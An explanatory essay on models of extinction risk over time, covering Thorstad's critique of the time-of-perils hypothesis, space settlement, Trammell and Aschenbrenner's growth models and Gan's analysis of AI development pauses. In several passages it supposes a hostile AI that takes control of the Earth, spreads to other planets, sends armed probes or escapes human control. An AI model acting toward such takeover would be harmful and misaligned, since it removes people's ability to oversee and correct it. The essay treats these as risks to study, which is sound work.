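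Clancy's own model concerns faster science, which makes people healthier and richer but could also bring forward engineered pandemics. He uses forecasts from a tournament in which specialists put the yearly risk of extinction about 140 times higher than "superforecasters" did, people with strong records in short-term forecasting. In one version of the model, faster science does more harm than good on the specialists' figures if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. On the superforecasters' figures, the future would have to be worth vastly more.

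## How low must the later risk be, and should we expect it to fall that far?

Suppose humanity faces a 30% risk of extinction in the first century. The later risk must then be below about 3.2% per century for humanity to last longer on average than it would under a permanent risk of 4.4% per century. A future of millions of years requires a far lower risk, and philosophers and economists disagree about whether there is good reason to expect one.

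### The break-even risk

If the two profiles in the ten-century example continue forever, the risk per century stays at 1% under the front-loaded profile and 4.4% under the even one. Under the front-loaded profile, humanity has a 70% chance of completing the first century, and each later century multiplies the chance of having survived by 0.99. The expected number of completed centuries is therefore 0.70/0.01 = 70. Under the even profile, it is 0.956/0.044, or about 22.

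This reverses the ranking. The even profile is still 1.19 centuries ahead at the end of the millennium, but after that humanity can expect another 63 centuries under the front-loaded profile and only 14 under the even one.

For other numbers, let x be the risk in the first century, l the risk in each later century and h the risk per century under the even profile. The expected lengths are (1 − x)/l and (1 − h)/h, so front-loading gives the longer future if

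x < 1 − l(1 − h)/h

If the later risk is 1% and the alternative is an even risk of 4.4% for ever, the first-century risk can be as high as 78%. The same inequality gives the highest acceptable later risk against that alternative.

| First-century risk | Later risk per century must be below |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4.1% |
| 30% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 2.3% |
| 78% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.46% |
| 99% | 0.046% |

If we judge futures by their average length, a low enough later risk can make up for any first-century risk short of certainty. But the average doesn't show how unequal the outcomes are. With a first-century risk of 78% and a later risk of 1%, the average is the same as under the even profile, but humanity dies out within a hundred years in more than three-quarters of cases.

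If the later risk levelled off at 1% per century, humanity's expected future would be longer than under the even profile. Extinction would still be certain eventually, as it is under any constant hazard, and humanity would have about one chance in 23,000 of surviving a thousand centuries.

### What a constant risk does to the value of the future

Many people who think extinction risk is high also think reducing it is vastly more important than anything else. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that these two beliefs fit together badly. If the risk is high and stays high, humanity probably has a short future, so preventing extinction now would save less.

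He starts with a simple model, which Harris, in *Summary*, a short account of the paper, traces to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century has the same value v, the risk per century is always r, and nothing of value happens after extinction. The expected value of the future is then

V = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth almost a thousand.

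Now suppose people can remove a fraction f of this century's risk but cannot change the risk in later centuries. The risk this century falls from r to (1 − f)r, so the chance of surviving it rises by fr. Surviving the century is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, or v/r in total. The expected gain is therefore fr × v/r = fv, which does not depend on r.

Removing half of this century's risk is therefore worth half a century, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Halving a larger risk raises the chance of survival more, but a larger constant risk also shortens the expected future in the same proportion. Removing all of this century's risk is worth one century at most. A reduction of one percentage point is worth less when the constant risk is higher. It is worth a twentieth of a century when the risk is 20%, and half a century when it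 is 2%.

Thorstad also considers actions with lasting effects. Cutting the risk in every future century by a fraction f is worth

(f/(1 − f)) × (v/r)

If the risk is 20% per century, permanently cutting it by a tenth is worth only five-ninths of a century, while permanently cutting it by nine-tenths is worth 45 centuries. These figures rise if later centuries are more valuable, but a high constant risk still makes humanity unlikely to reach the best ones.

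Bostrom's argument for putting existential risk first relied on survivors having a future of billions of years. In Thorstad's simple model, a 20% risk per century leaves no realistic hope of such a future. Reducing this century's risk by one part in a trillion would then be worth a trillionth of a century, and Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty might be worth more.

The result fv measures the benefit of reducing a risk within a given future. To choose between two futures, we need to compare their values of V, which depend heavily on the lasting risk. A future with a constant risk of 1% is worth 99 centuries, while one with 4.4% is worth 22.

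### How short and how safe the two phases must be

Thorstad thinks the time of perils hypothesis is the best way to combine high present risk with a very valuable future. The phrase "time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined many planets on which a species learns enough science to destroy itself. Some of these civilisations limit what they may do and survive, while others perish. The philosopher Derek Parfit similarly thought that people now live at the "hinge of history", an unusually influential time. Ord, the best-known recent defender of the hypothesis, puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six and hopes for a long, safe future after the dangerous period.

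In Thorstad's version, the risk is r per century for N centuries and then drops for ever to a lower level, l. Let V_peril be the value of a future stuck at the high risk and V_safe the value of one at the low risk, both calculated with the simple model. The value of the future is their average, weighted by the chance of reaching safety:

V = [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] V_peril + (1 − r)ᴺ V_safe

If N is 1, r is 30% and l is 1%, the formula gives the 70 centuries of the front-loaded profile. A second century at 30% reduces this to 50, a third to 35 and a fourth to 26. A fifth reduces it to 19, which is less than the 22 centuries of the even profile. With these numbers, the front-loaded profile is better only if the dangerous period lasts no more than four centuries.

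Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is now worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f r (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ V_safe

The part before the plus sign is never more than the value of one century. The part after it is the increase in humanity's chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of the safe future, and it shrinks exponentially as the dangerous period gets longer. The next table, from Thorstad's paper, shows the value, measured in centuries, of removing a tenth of this century's risk when the risk during the dangerous period is 20% per century.

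| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

(The paper's text gives 160 centuries for two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.1%, but its formula and table give 16.)

Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day and can expect a long life if they outlive the danger. The first faces this risk for a weekend and should spend a great deal on surviving. The second faces it for a year and has almost no chance of surviving the year, so it makes more sense for them to enjoy their remaining days.

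Harris summarises the requirement as fewer than 50 dangerous centuries, followed by a risk of less than 1% per century. These limits are very loose. At a 20% risk per century, humanity has about one chance in 70,000 of surviving 50 centuries. For the safe future to matter much, the dangerous period can last a few centuries at most.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimate that humanity faced a natural extinction risk of less than about 0.012% per century for most of its history, but such a low risk would be new in a world with very powerful technology. Thorstad points out that people who believe present risk is high usually blame technology for it. Since future technology will probably be much more powerful, they need to explain why the danger will fall.

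### Growing wisdom

Sagan attributed the danger to humanity's power growing faster than its wisdom, and thought it would pass if wisdom caught up. Ord develops this by treating humanity as a single agent that is still young. As it matures, it could acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity, even if individual people become no more virtuous. Bostrom suggested more cautiously that an optimist might expect prejudice to recede and people to get better at thinking about global risks.

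Thorstad objects that none of them explains how wisdom would grow so much, or how it would reduce the risk so far. He takes unity as an example. A country acting alone has reason to protect its own people, whereas a united humanity would protect everyone. But India and China each contain more than 15% of the world's population. Even compared with a country that had only 5%, a united humanity would have twenty times as many people to protect, so extinction would matter at most twenty times more to the decision-maker.

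Some governments have appointed commissioners for future generations or set up citizens' assemblies to represent them, and these bodies have increased attention to climate change. But Thorstad doubts that voters would accept a government much more patient than they are, especially if it demanded large sacrifices for people in the distant future.

These objections show that no single virtue obviously produces the required fall in risk. They don't establish how much risk would fall if decision-makers cared twenty times more about it. It could fall by much more than a factor of twenty if the main dangers are easy to prevent, but might barely fall if they are very hard to prevent. Some uses of the hypothesis also don't need an enormous reduction, since risk only has to fall from 30% to about 3% for the front-loaded profile to beat the even one. Greater wisdom could plausibly contribute to a tenfold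 fall, but we have little reason to expect it to produce the thousandfold fall that the largest estimates of future value depend on.

### Settling space

A single disaster can wipe out a species that lives on only one planet. For this reason, Sagan thought every surviving civilisation would have to settle space, and the astronomer Milan Ćirković has defended the idea at length. If ten settlements each had an independent 20% risk of destruction in a given century, the chance of losing all ten would be about one in ten million.

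The calculation assumes that the settlements' risks are independent. If there were also a 1% chance per century of a disaster that destroyed every settlement, the total risk would be at least 1% per century, however many settlements there were.

Thorstad argues that the main dangers are of this shared kind. Settlements beyond Earth would protect humanity well against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk for the next century at only one in 10,000. Most of his one-in-six estimate comes from engineered pandemics and from AI whose goals conflict with people's. Thorstad thinks that an AI able to take control of the Earth could probably also reach Mars, and that people able to release a pathogen across the Earth could probably carry it to another planet. Settlements many light years apart would have more warning, but he expects those to take many millennia, and at a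 risk of 20% per century humanity has only an 11% chance of surviving ten centuries.

*Space settlement and the time of perils*, an essay on the EA Forum, replies that some groups would probably leave the Earth for religious or moral reasons, or specifically to preserve humanity, and would cut off contact with other worlds. Computer viruses, hostile AI and dangerous ideas can travel at the speed of light, but they can harm a settlement only if it receives them. Great distances would make attack difficult and leave people with less to fight about. Only a few settlements would need to survive, so it wouldn't matter if most failed to isolate themselves.

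Readers of the essay objected that an AI that wanted to kill everyone could send armed probes, which need no receiver, and that a spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years. They also argued that early settlements would be fragile and would need advanced technology, and perhaps supplies from Earth, to keep people alive. One reader argued that settling the galaxy could raise the total risk, because any settlement might invent something that destroys all the others. If each of a hundred settlements had a 0.1% chance per century of doing so, the shared risk would be about 9.5% per century.

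Space settlement could therefore plausibly make humanity safer in the very long run, provided that defence is easier than attack over great distances. But in Thorstad's model the risk has to fall sharply within the next few centuries, and space settlement is a weak reason to expect that.

### The Kuznets curve

In economics, an environmental Kuznets curve is a pattern in which pollution rises as a poor country industrialises and then falls once the country is rich. Richer people gain less from additional goods, so they are more willing to pay for clean air and water. In 2020, Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed a similar curve for existential risk. In his model, consumption raises the risk and spending on safety lowers it. As people become richer, they move more labour and research into safety, and under some conditions the risk falls exponentially.

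Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he has three main doubts. First, the worst dangers seem to come from technology itself, whereas the hazard in the 2020 model comes from consumption. Second, extra workers may be unable to make the world safer without new inventions, which can themselves be dangerous. For example, stopping a large asteroid requires a way to deflect it, but the same method could steer an asteroid towards the Earth. Third, the model assumes that society divides its resources in the best possible way, but safety benefits the whole world, so each country has an incentive to let others pay for it.

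In their 2024 paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner present a different model, which they believe withstands Thorstad's criticism of the earlier draft. Let A be the level of technology, which sets the most that people could consume. They actually consume a share x of this and give up the rest for safety, by banning risky processes or paying for services such as pandemic detection. The hazard is

hazard = δ̄ Aᵅ xᵝ

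where δ̄ is a constant, α measures how strongly technology raises the hazard and β how strongly restraint lowers it. Technology now creates danger directly, which answers Thorstad's first doubt.

A planner chooses x over time. At first people are poor, so extra consumption is very valuable and the future is worth less than it will be later. The planner therefore gives up nothing for safety, and the hazard rises with technology. Eventually restraint becomes worthwhile, and the planner gives up a growing share of possible consumption. The hazard then falls even though technology still advances. Actual consumption keeps rising, but more slowly than technology.

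The outcome depends on θ, the measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If θ is above 1, the hazard eventually falls at a yearly rate of

g(β − α)(θ − 1)/(β + θ − 1)

where g is the growth rate of technology. The cumulative hazard is then finite and humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely. If θ is exactly 1, the hazard falls only in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow. If θ is below 1, it levels off above zero.

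The planner always balances the benefit of consuming a little more against the extra danger, which equals the hazard multiplied by the value of civilisation's future. When θ is above 1, the benefit of each further 1% increase in consumption shrinks towards zero, while the value of the future approaches a fixed level. The planner therefore accepts less and less hazard.

All this requires β to be greater than α, which means that people would become safer if they kept their consumption constant and spent all the gains from new technology on safety. Otherwise catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero. Thorstad's second doubt is about this assumption, and the model gives no independent evidence for it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner do note that people now make some sacrifices for existential safety, whereas 300 years ago hardly anyone had thought of a human-made existential catastrophe.

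Their simulation begins in about 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. In it, the hazard is now about 0.1% a year, rises for about another 25 years and then declines. Humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely from now on is about 65%, but this figure is only illustrative, because they chose some of the inputs to make the curve easy to see.

That figure is close to the 64% in the ten-century example, but the pattern of risk is very different from that of a single dangerous century. With the simulation's inputs, the formula implies that the hazard eventually falls by 0.4% a year, halving about every 170 years. Only about a third of the remaining cumulative hazard comes in the next hundred years. If growing wealth is what makes humanity safe, the danger may fade over many centuries instead of ending soon.

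The planner in this simulation discounts future welfare at 2% a year and still eventually makes humanity safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that greater wealth affects policy much as greater patience does. This weakens Thorstad's objection that voters are too impatient, because people could choose safety to protect their own increasingly comfortable lives.

The model's planner acts for the whole world and counts the whole loss from a catastrophe, so the model doesn't solve the problem of countries leaving the cost of safety to one another. If decision-makers counted only a twentieth of the loss, as a country with 5% of the world's population might, then on the model's formulas they would start to sacrifice consumption about a century later than the planner. The hazard would still fall eventually, but only after peaking at more than 1% a year, and the chance of indefinite survival would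 drop from 65% to a few per cent at most.

Wealth also reduces risk only if people spend some of it on safety. In Growiec and Prettner's model of an economy run by AI, nobody acts to reduce existential risk, and faster growth raises the hazard. In one version, the hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so it rises by the same amount every year while consumption grows exponentially. The evidence that θ is above 1 suggests that richer people will want more safety, but the growth models don't cover whether governments can cooperate well enough to provide it.

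### Protective AI

Thorstad sets aside one possible route to safety, in which advanced AI allows a single authority to control all other existential risks, because he considers the questions it raises too difficult to settle in the same paper. In *Charting the precipice*, a report for Rethink Priorities, David Bernard lists 18 premises that might be necessary for the view that AI makes the present very dangerous but can also secure a long and immensely valuable future.

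Five of the premises concern later safety. An AI that shares human goals would have to be able to deal with the other existential risks. It would have to prevent anyone from creating a hostile AI later. Its goals would have to stay compatible with people's indefinitely, through every new version. It would have to stay out of the control of people with bad intentions. And there would have to be no unknown danger that destroys humanity before anyone finds a defence. Bernard adds that some protective measures might require surveillance or a loss of freedom that people would refuse to accept.

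If all 18 premises were necessary, independent and 50% likely, the whole view would be about 0.0004% likely. At 75% each, it would be about 0.6% likely. Bernard warns that the calculation is only illustrative. Splitting any claim into enough steps can make it look improbable. Some premises may also be unnecessary, and many are correlated, since an AI able to prevent pandemics would probably also be better at stopping a hostile AI.

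Several of the 18 concern ethics or the quality of future lives, so they aren't needed to estimate later extinction risk. If we count only the five about later safety, and each independently has a 75% chance of being true, the probability that all five are true would be 24%.

Even a fairly small chance that the risk falls can give the front-loaded profile a longer expected future than the even one. Suppose the risk is 30% in the first century, then falls to 1% with probability q and otherwise stays at 30% for ever. The expected future is longer than the even profile's 22 centuries if q is above about 29%. If the risk would fall to 0.1% instead of 1%, q only needs to be above about 3%.

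*Extinction risk and longtermism*, an EA Forum essay by the same author as the one on space, suggests a 5% or 10% probability that AI, space settlement or an unforeseen development will ensure humanity's long-term survival. Asked why the figure was not 0.5% or 50%, the author called it a subjective judgement. A 10% probability would be enough to justify a 30% extinction risk in the first century if the later risk were 0.1%, but not if it were 1%.

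The same sort of probability greatly changes Thorstad's result about reducing risk. Suppose this century's risk is 20%, with a 10% chance that it then falls permanently to 0.01% and a 90% chance that it stays at 20%. Removing a tenth of this century's risk would be worth about 20 centuries, but only a tenth of a century if the risk were certain to stay at 20%. Almost all of this value comes from the 10% chance that the risk falls. Bernard notes that anyone who relies on this kind of argument has to be comfortable with letting small probabilities of very large benefits determine what they do.

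The essay gives another reason why AI might not remain a constant danger. Creating superintelligent AI may be a transition risk, which would not recur every century. Superintelligence may also be impossible, in which case that danger never existed. Other risks would remain either way, so these possibilities support a fall in total risk only to the extent that AI accounts for that total.

### When the hazard is constant but unknown

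Estimated risk can fall even if nothing makes the world safer. Suppose the hazard never changes, but nobody knows whether it is 1% or 10% per century, and both seem equally likely. The estimate for the first century is their average, 5.5%. If humanity survives, the lower figure becomes more plausible, because survival is more likely when the hazard is low. After n centuries, the probability that it is the lower one is

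0.99ⁿ / (0.99ⁿ + 0.90ⁿ)

| Centuries survived | Probability that the hazard is 1% | Estimated risk for the next century |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 72% | 3.5% |
| 20 | 87% | 2.2% |
| 50 | 99% | 1.1% |

In this future, the fiftieth century is no safer than the first. Viewed from the start, the estimated risk is still high at first and low later, as in a front-loaded profile, because survival is evidence that humanity was in the safer world all along.

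Uncertainty of this kind makes the expected future much longer. A constant risk of 5.5% per century would give humanity an expected 17 centuries. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 10%, the expected length is the average of 99 and 9 centuries, which is 54. A long future is much more likely than it would be at the average risk, because nearly all long futures occur in the case where the risk is 1%.

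*Extinction risk and longtermism* applies this point to the Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change, which assumed an extinction risk of 0.1% a year. If that rate were constant and certain, humanity would have less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought the rate was at least ten times too high. If 0.1% and 0.01% a year are equally likely, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 18%.

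Uncertainty about how high the risk is does not by itself change the simple model's result about reducing risk. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century whether the risk is 1% or 10% in every century, so it is worth the same to someone who doesn't know which is true. The benefit is larger only if there is some chance that the risk is high now and will be low later in the same world. Combining the high risk of one possible world with the long future of another would exaggerate the benefit.

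The choice between profiles depends partly on whether a forecast of lower risk describes a real change or only what people expect to learn. With the unknown hazard, humanity would have about a 63% chance of surviving ten centuries, almost the same as in the ten-century example, and would survive for an expected 54 centuries in all. A front-loaded profile that settles at 1% exceeds that expected survival time only if its first-century risk is below 46%, compared with a limit of 78% against a known risk of 4.4%.

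Suppose people could take a single 30% risk of extinction that, if they survived, would leave the hazard at 1% per century. If the hazard is currently 10%, taking the risk raises humanity's expected future from 9 centuries to 70. If the hazard is already 1%, it shortens the expected future from 99 centuries to 70. If the two hazards are equally likely, the gamble adds 16 centuries on average. But if humanity first survives ten centuries without gambling, the probability that the hazard is 1% rises to 72%. Humanity could then expect about 74 more centuries without the gamble, so taking it would shorten the expected future by about four.

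## Does getting through a dangerous period faster lower the total risk?

Faster progress lowers the total risk if the danger comes from staying at a given level of technology. The risk rises at first because humanity reaches the dangerous levels sooner, but the total falls because humanity spends less time at each one. If the danger comes from developing something new, faster progress can lower the total, leave it unchanged or raise it. Faster progress can also raise the total if the world's defences need a fixed number of years to mature.

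### Adding up risk by level of technology

Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with a model in which the hazard depends only on the level of technology, A. Technology here includes protective advances, such as vaccines, as well as dangerous ones. The level A rises without limit and passes through each value once.

Instead of adding up the hazard date by date, they add it up by level of technology. Each level then contributes its hazard multiplied by the time humanity spends there, and that time is shorter when technology advances faster. If δ(A) is the hazard at level A, and Ȧ is the speed at which technology is rising when it passes that level, then

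∫ δ(Aₜ) dt = ∫ δ(A) × (1/Ȧ) dA

The left side integrates over dates and the right side over levels of technology, but both give the same total. Acceleration makes 1/Ȧ smaller and leaves δ(A) unchanged, so the total falls.

Suppose humanity has to pass through three stages of technology before it is safe. The table compares spending 50 years in each stage with spending 25.

| Stage | Hazard per year | Cumulative hazard, 50 years each | Cumulative hazard, 25 years each |
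|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.4% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Total | | 0.35 | 0.175 |

Humanity has a 70% chance of reaching safety at the slower pace and an 84% chance at the faster one. But its chance of surviving the first 50 years is lower at the faster pace, 86% compared with 90%, because the second stage comes sooner. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out, people living through an acceleration could wrongly conclude that it had reduced humanity's chances of reaching safety.

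Getting through a dangerous period faster lowers the total risk only if the advance lasts. If technology jumps ahead for a few years and then falls back to its old path, humanity still has to go through all the later stages. It has also spent some time at a higher level of technology, which adds to the total risk if that level is more dangerous.

The cumulative hazard must also be finite. If the hazard never falls fast enough, humanity has no chance of indefinite survival at either pace, and a temporary acceleration makes no difference, though a permanent one might. Suppose the hazard is 1% a year divided by A, and A starts at 1. If A grows by 2% a year, the cumulative hazard is 0.5 and humanity has a 61% chance of surviving indefinitely. If A instead rises by a fixed 0.02 each year, the hazard falls too slowly and the chance is zero.

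### A ten-year leap

In the simulation that gives humanity a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely, the hazard is now about 0.1% a year and technology grows by 2% a year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate what would happen if technology suddenly advanced by ten years' worth of growth, or about 22%. Humanity would skip the hazard of those ten years. Since the hazard is also growing by 2% a year at this stage, the reduction is

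0.001 × ∫₀¹⁰ e^(0.02t) dt ≈ 0.011

This multiplies the chance of survival by about 1.011, which raises it by about 0.7 percentage points.

Right after the leap, the hazard would be 0.12% a year instead of 0.10%. By the model's formulas, humanity would be about 0.4 percentage points less likely to survive the next 15 years, but more likely to survive indefinitely.

Still, 0.7 points is a small gain for such a large leap. A one-year leap would add less than 0.07 points, about as much as cutting the hazard by a tenth for the next ten years.

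A sustained acceleration can have a further benefit if policy responds well. The prospect of a richer future makes survival more valuable, so the planner in the model has reason to give up more consumption for safety before the extra wealth arrives.

### When humanity cannot survive indefinitely

Acceleration can shorten humanity's expected future if humanity cannot survive indefinitely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that this can happen when θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, is below 1. The hazard then settles at a level above zero, and faster growth brings humanity to that level sooner. A world that stopped developing at a safer stage could last much longer.

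If θ is 0.5 and the simulation's other inputs stay the same, the paper's formula gives a long-run hazard of about 0.5% a year. Humanity could expect to survive for about 200 years after reaching that level, compared with 1,000 years if technology stopped at today's hazard of 0.1% a year. The argument for speed is therefore much weaker for someone who thinks lasting safety is unachievable.

### Risk from new developments

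Trammell and Aschenbrenner model transition risk by making the hazard proportional to the speed of development raised to a power, ζ (zeta):

hazard = δ̄ Aᵅ Ȧ^ζ xᵝ

The other symbols mean the same as in the model of state risk, so x is still the share of possible consumption that people keep. If policy stays the same, doubling the speed multiplies the hazard by 2^ζ but halves the time spent on each stretch of technology. It therefore multiplies the total risk from each stretch by 2^(ζ−1). That total falls if ζ is below 1, stays the same if ζ is 1, and rises if ζ is above 1.

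Hurrying across an icy pavement is an example of ζ below 1. A person who hurries is more likely to slip in any given second than if they walked, but they spend fewer seconds on the ice. If going twice as fast makes a slip less than twice as likely per second, hurrying lowers their chance of falling before they reach the other side. When ζ is 0, going faster doesn't raise the risk per second, so only the time spent exposed matters, as for a swimmer in cold water.

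In Russian roulette, ζ is 1, because a player who pulls the trigger a fixed number of times runs the same total risk whether the pulls are a minute or a year apart.

Driving on a mountain road is more like the case where ζ is above 1. Doubling the speed more than doubles the danger per minute, so the driver is more likely to crash before reaching the end. The same might be true of developing new technologies faster if they interact dangerously, or if people have too little time to learn from one before the next arrives.

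The value of ζ can make an enormous difference. Suppose the risk in the even profile comes from a series of technological steps that normally takes ten centuries and ends in safety. The table shows humanity's chance of surviving the whole series at three speeds.

| ζ | Ten centuries | Five centuries | One century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 80% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 73% | 87% |
| 1 | 64% | 64% | 64% |
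| 1.5 | 64% | 53% | 24% |
| 2 | 64% | 41% | 1% |

When ζ is 1, speed only changes the timing of the risk, so the slower path is slightly better if every century is worth the same. Trammell and Aschenbrenner don't estimate ζ, so their model can't show which row is closest to the truth.

In both Charles Jones's 2016 "Russian roulette" model and his 2024 model of AI, ζ is implicitly 1, so each proportional advance in technology carries the same risk however quickly it happens. Making fewer advances still lowers the total risk. If ten steps each carry a 4.4% risk, stopping after five raises the chance of survival from 64% to 80%, while taking all ten more slowly leaves it at 64%.

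In these models, people should stop at some level of technology if extra consumption loses its value fast enough, because another step would add little to their lives but put all of those lives at risk. *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, please!, describes an exception in Jones's 2024 paper. People might accept more risk from AI if it could help them live longer, because they would gain extra life and not just extra wealth.

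### How safety policy changes the threshold

Faster development can be safer if people respond to the greater danger by taking more precautions. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the planner gives up more consumption when development speeds up. If θ is above 1 and the planner is already making sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk as long as

ζ < 1 + β/(θ − 1)

where β measures how strongly restraint lowers the hazard. If β is 2 and θ is 1.5, as in the simulation, the threshold rises from 1 to 5. In the Russian roulette case, briefly doubling the speed would then reduce the risk from that stretch of technology by about 43% instead of leaving it unchanged. Before the planner starts making sacrifices, the threshold is still 1.

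This result depends partly on how precautions work. In the model, a single cut in consumption protects against every experiment under way at the time. Halving the risk from each of two experiments therefore means halving consumption for two periods if they happen one after the other, but for only one period if they happen together.

Some precautions protect against many experiments at once. For example, a single system that monitors wastewater for new diseases can detect a leak from any number of laboratories, whereas every laboratory needs its own safety equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula gives too much weight to shared precautions like wastewater monitoring.

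### The safest speed

Trammell and Aschenbrenner published a revision of the paper in December 2025. In the 2024 draft they mainly asked whether an acceleration would raise or lower the total risk, but in the revision they look for the growth rate that minimizes it. According to the new abstract, this rate is usually above zero and could easily be high. When growth is below this rate, faster development makes people both richer and safer.

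Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that if the danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, there may be a limit to how fast humanity can safely go, but the safest rate is above zero as long as there is any state risk. This passage is from their revised paper, as quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers.

The 2024 formula for transition risk sets the hazard to zero when development stops, so stopping is always the safest choice under it. If existing technology carries its own risk, stopping is dangerous too.

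A simple calculation shows how the two risks combine. Suppose that, at today's pace, a given stretch of technology adds a to the cumulative hazard through state risk and b through transition risk, and that ζ is 2 for the transition risk. At s times today's pace, the total is

a/s + bs

which is lowest when s = √(a/b). If a is 0.4 and b is 0.1, the safest pace is twice today's, and the total falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.4, the safest pace is half of today's, and the total again falls to 0.4.

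A safest rate above zero is therefore a reason not to stop completely. Whether humanity should move faster than it does now depends on the sizes of the two risks and on ζ, none of which anyone has measured.

### When safety does not speed up

The argument about state risk assumes that everything affecting the hazard speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which it doesn't. The hazard at time t is Aₜxₜ, where A is technology and x now represents policies and tools that make the world safer at their own pace:

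Aₜ = (1 + t)ᵏ and xₜ = (1 + t)⁻²

If k is below 1, the cumulative hazard is 1/(1 − k). When k is 0.5, the total is 2 and humanity has a 14% chance of surviving indefinitely. Raising k to 0.9 increases the total to 10, which cuts the chance to about one in 22,000. If k is 1 or more, the total is infinite and the chance is zero.

How far international treaties and practical experience develop might depend more on how many years have passed than on the general level of technology. If so, faster technological progress would leave people less prepared for each new danger.

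*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines the same problem in AI development. Slowing down adds months of state risk and does not by itself change the transition risk from each advance, but it gives researchers more time to find ways to reduce both. Gan's numbers come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that scenario, 18 months of development at full speed carry a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. The 75% figure is an assumption for the model, not a measured risk.

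Gan also considers what happens if safety research achieves nothing. A 12-month pause at the start still lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, while a pause beginning in month 15 raises it by 7.7 points. The early pause adds only about 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, because AI is not yet very dangerous. Computing power continues to grow during the pause, so the developer later gets through the more dangerous levels faster, which removes about 0.201 from the cumulative hazard. The later pause keeps AI at a much more dangerous level for a year.

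These results fit the argument for speed, even though one favours a pause. The early pause lowers the risk because it shortens the time humanity spends at the worst levels. Rules that slow every stage have no such benefit if safety research is useless. In Gan's scenario, one such rule, which sets minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research, raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

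### Poor policy

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that if policy is worse than what the planner in their model would choose, acceleration could be less beneficial or even harmful. They also cite Shulman and Thornley's argument that actual policy on existential risk is far from optimal.

In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that fear of being conquered can lead countries to spend money on war and dangerous technology however rich they are. If so, greater wealth may not make them much more cautious.

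Even if bad policy makes every level of technology more dangerous, getting through faster still lowers the total risk, provided that the total is finite and the hazard depends only on the level. The basic argument fails when speed makes policy worse, for example because rivals skip precautions to stay ahead. Doubling the speed halves the time spent at each level, so the total risk stays the same if the hazard at each level also doubles, and rises if the hazard more than doubles.

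In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, progress lowers risk partly by bringing strict regulation sooner, so they don't present their result as an argument against regulation.

### Developing protective technology first

People may also be able to change the order in which technologies arrive by advancing protective ones and delaying dangerous ones, which Bostrom calls "differential technological development". Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that supporting vaccines while discouraging technologies that help people engineer pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than changing the speed of all research.

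Selective development lowers the hazard at a given stage instead of shortening the time spent there. In the earlier example with three stages of 50 years, suppose a protective technology arrived in time to halve the hazard in the second stage. The chance of reaching safety would rise from 70% to 78% at the same speed. Doubling the speed as well would raise it to 88%.

Gan models this kind of choice in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). An AI developer moves computing power from serving customers to safety research, while AI capabilities advance on their original schedule. When this reduces the services customers receive over 18 months by 11.5%, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If the original probability is 25%, it falls to 14%.

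In both cases, the result is within one percentage point of that achieved by the best rule Gan tested that could also slow capability research. So at this budget, slowing capability research adds little to what extra safety research can achieve. With a larger budget, taking still more computing power from customers becomes very costly, and slowing capability research becomes more worthwhile.

All of this depends on safety research being productive. If it provides no protection, moving computing power into it from capability research increases the total risk in Gan's model, because it prolongs exposure to state risk. If there is only transition risk, the delay itself does no harm.

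It can also be hard to advance one technology without another. Some AI safety research makes AI more capable, for instance, so doing more of it could also bring the danger forward. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), an earlier version of Clancy's paper, discusses the mathematician John von Neumann's doubts about controlling technology. He seems to have thought people could change the order of development by only a few years. If transformative AI is near, even a few years could be valuable.

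### Stopping altogether

If technology stopped permanently and nothing else changed, the hazard would stay at its current level, which rules out indefinite survival. At 0.1% a year, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years and less than a 1% chance of surviving 5,000.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner make a similar point about returning to an earlier stage. The hazard may have been much lower in 1924 than it is today, but a world sent back to that year would largely have to repeat the nuclear standoffs and dangerous advances in biology that followed. If the world were sent back often enough, one of the repetitions would presumably end in catastrophe.

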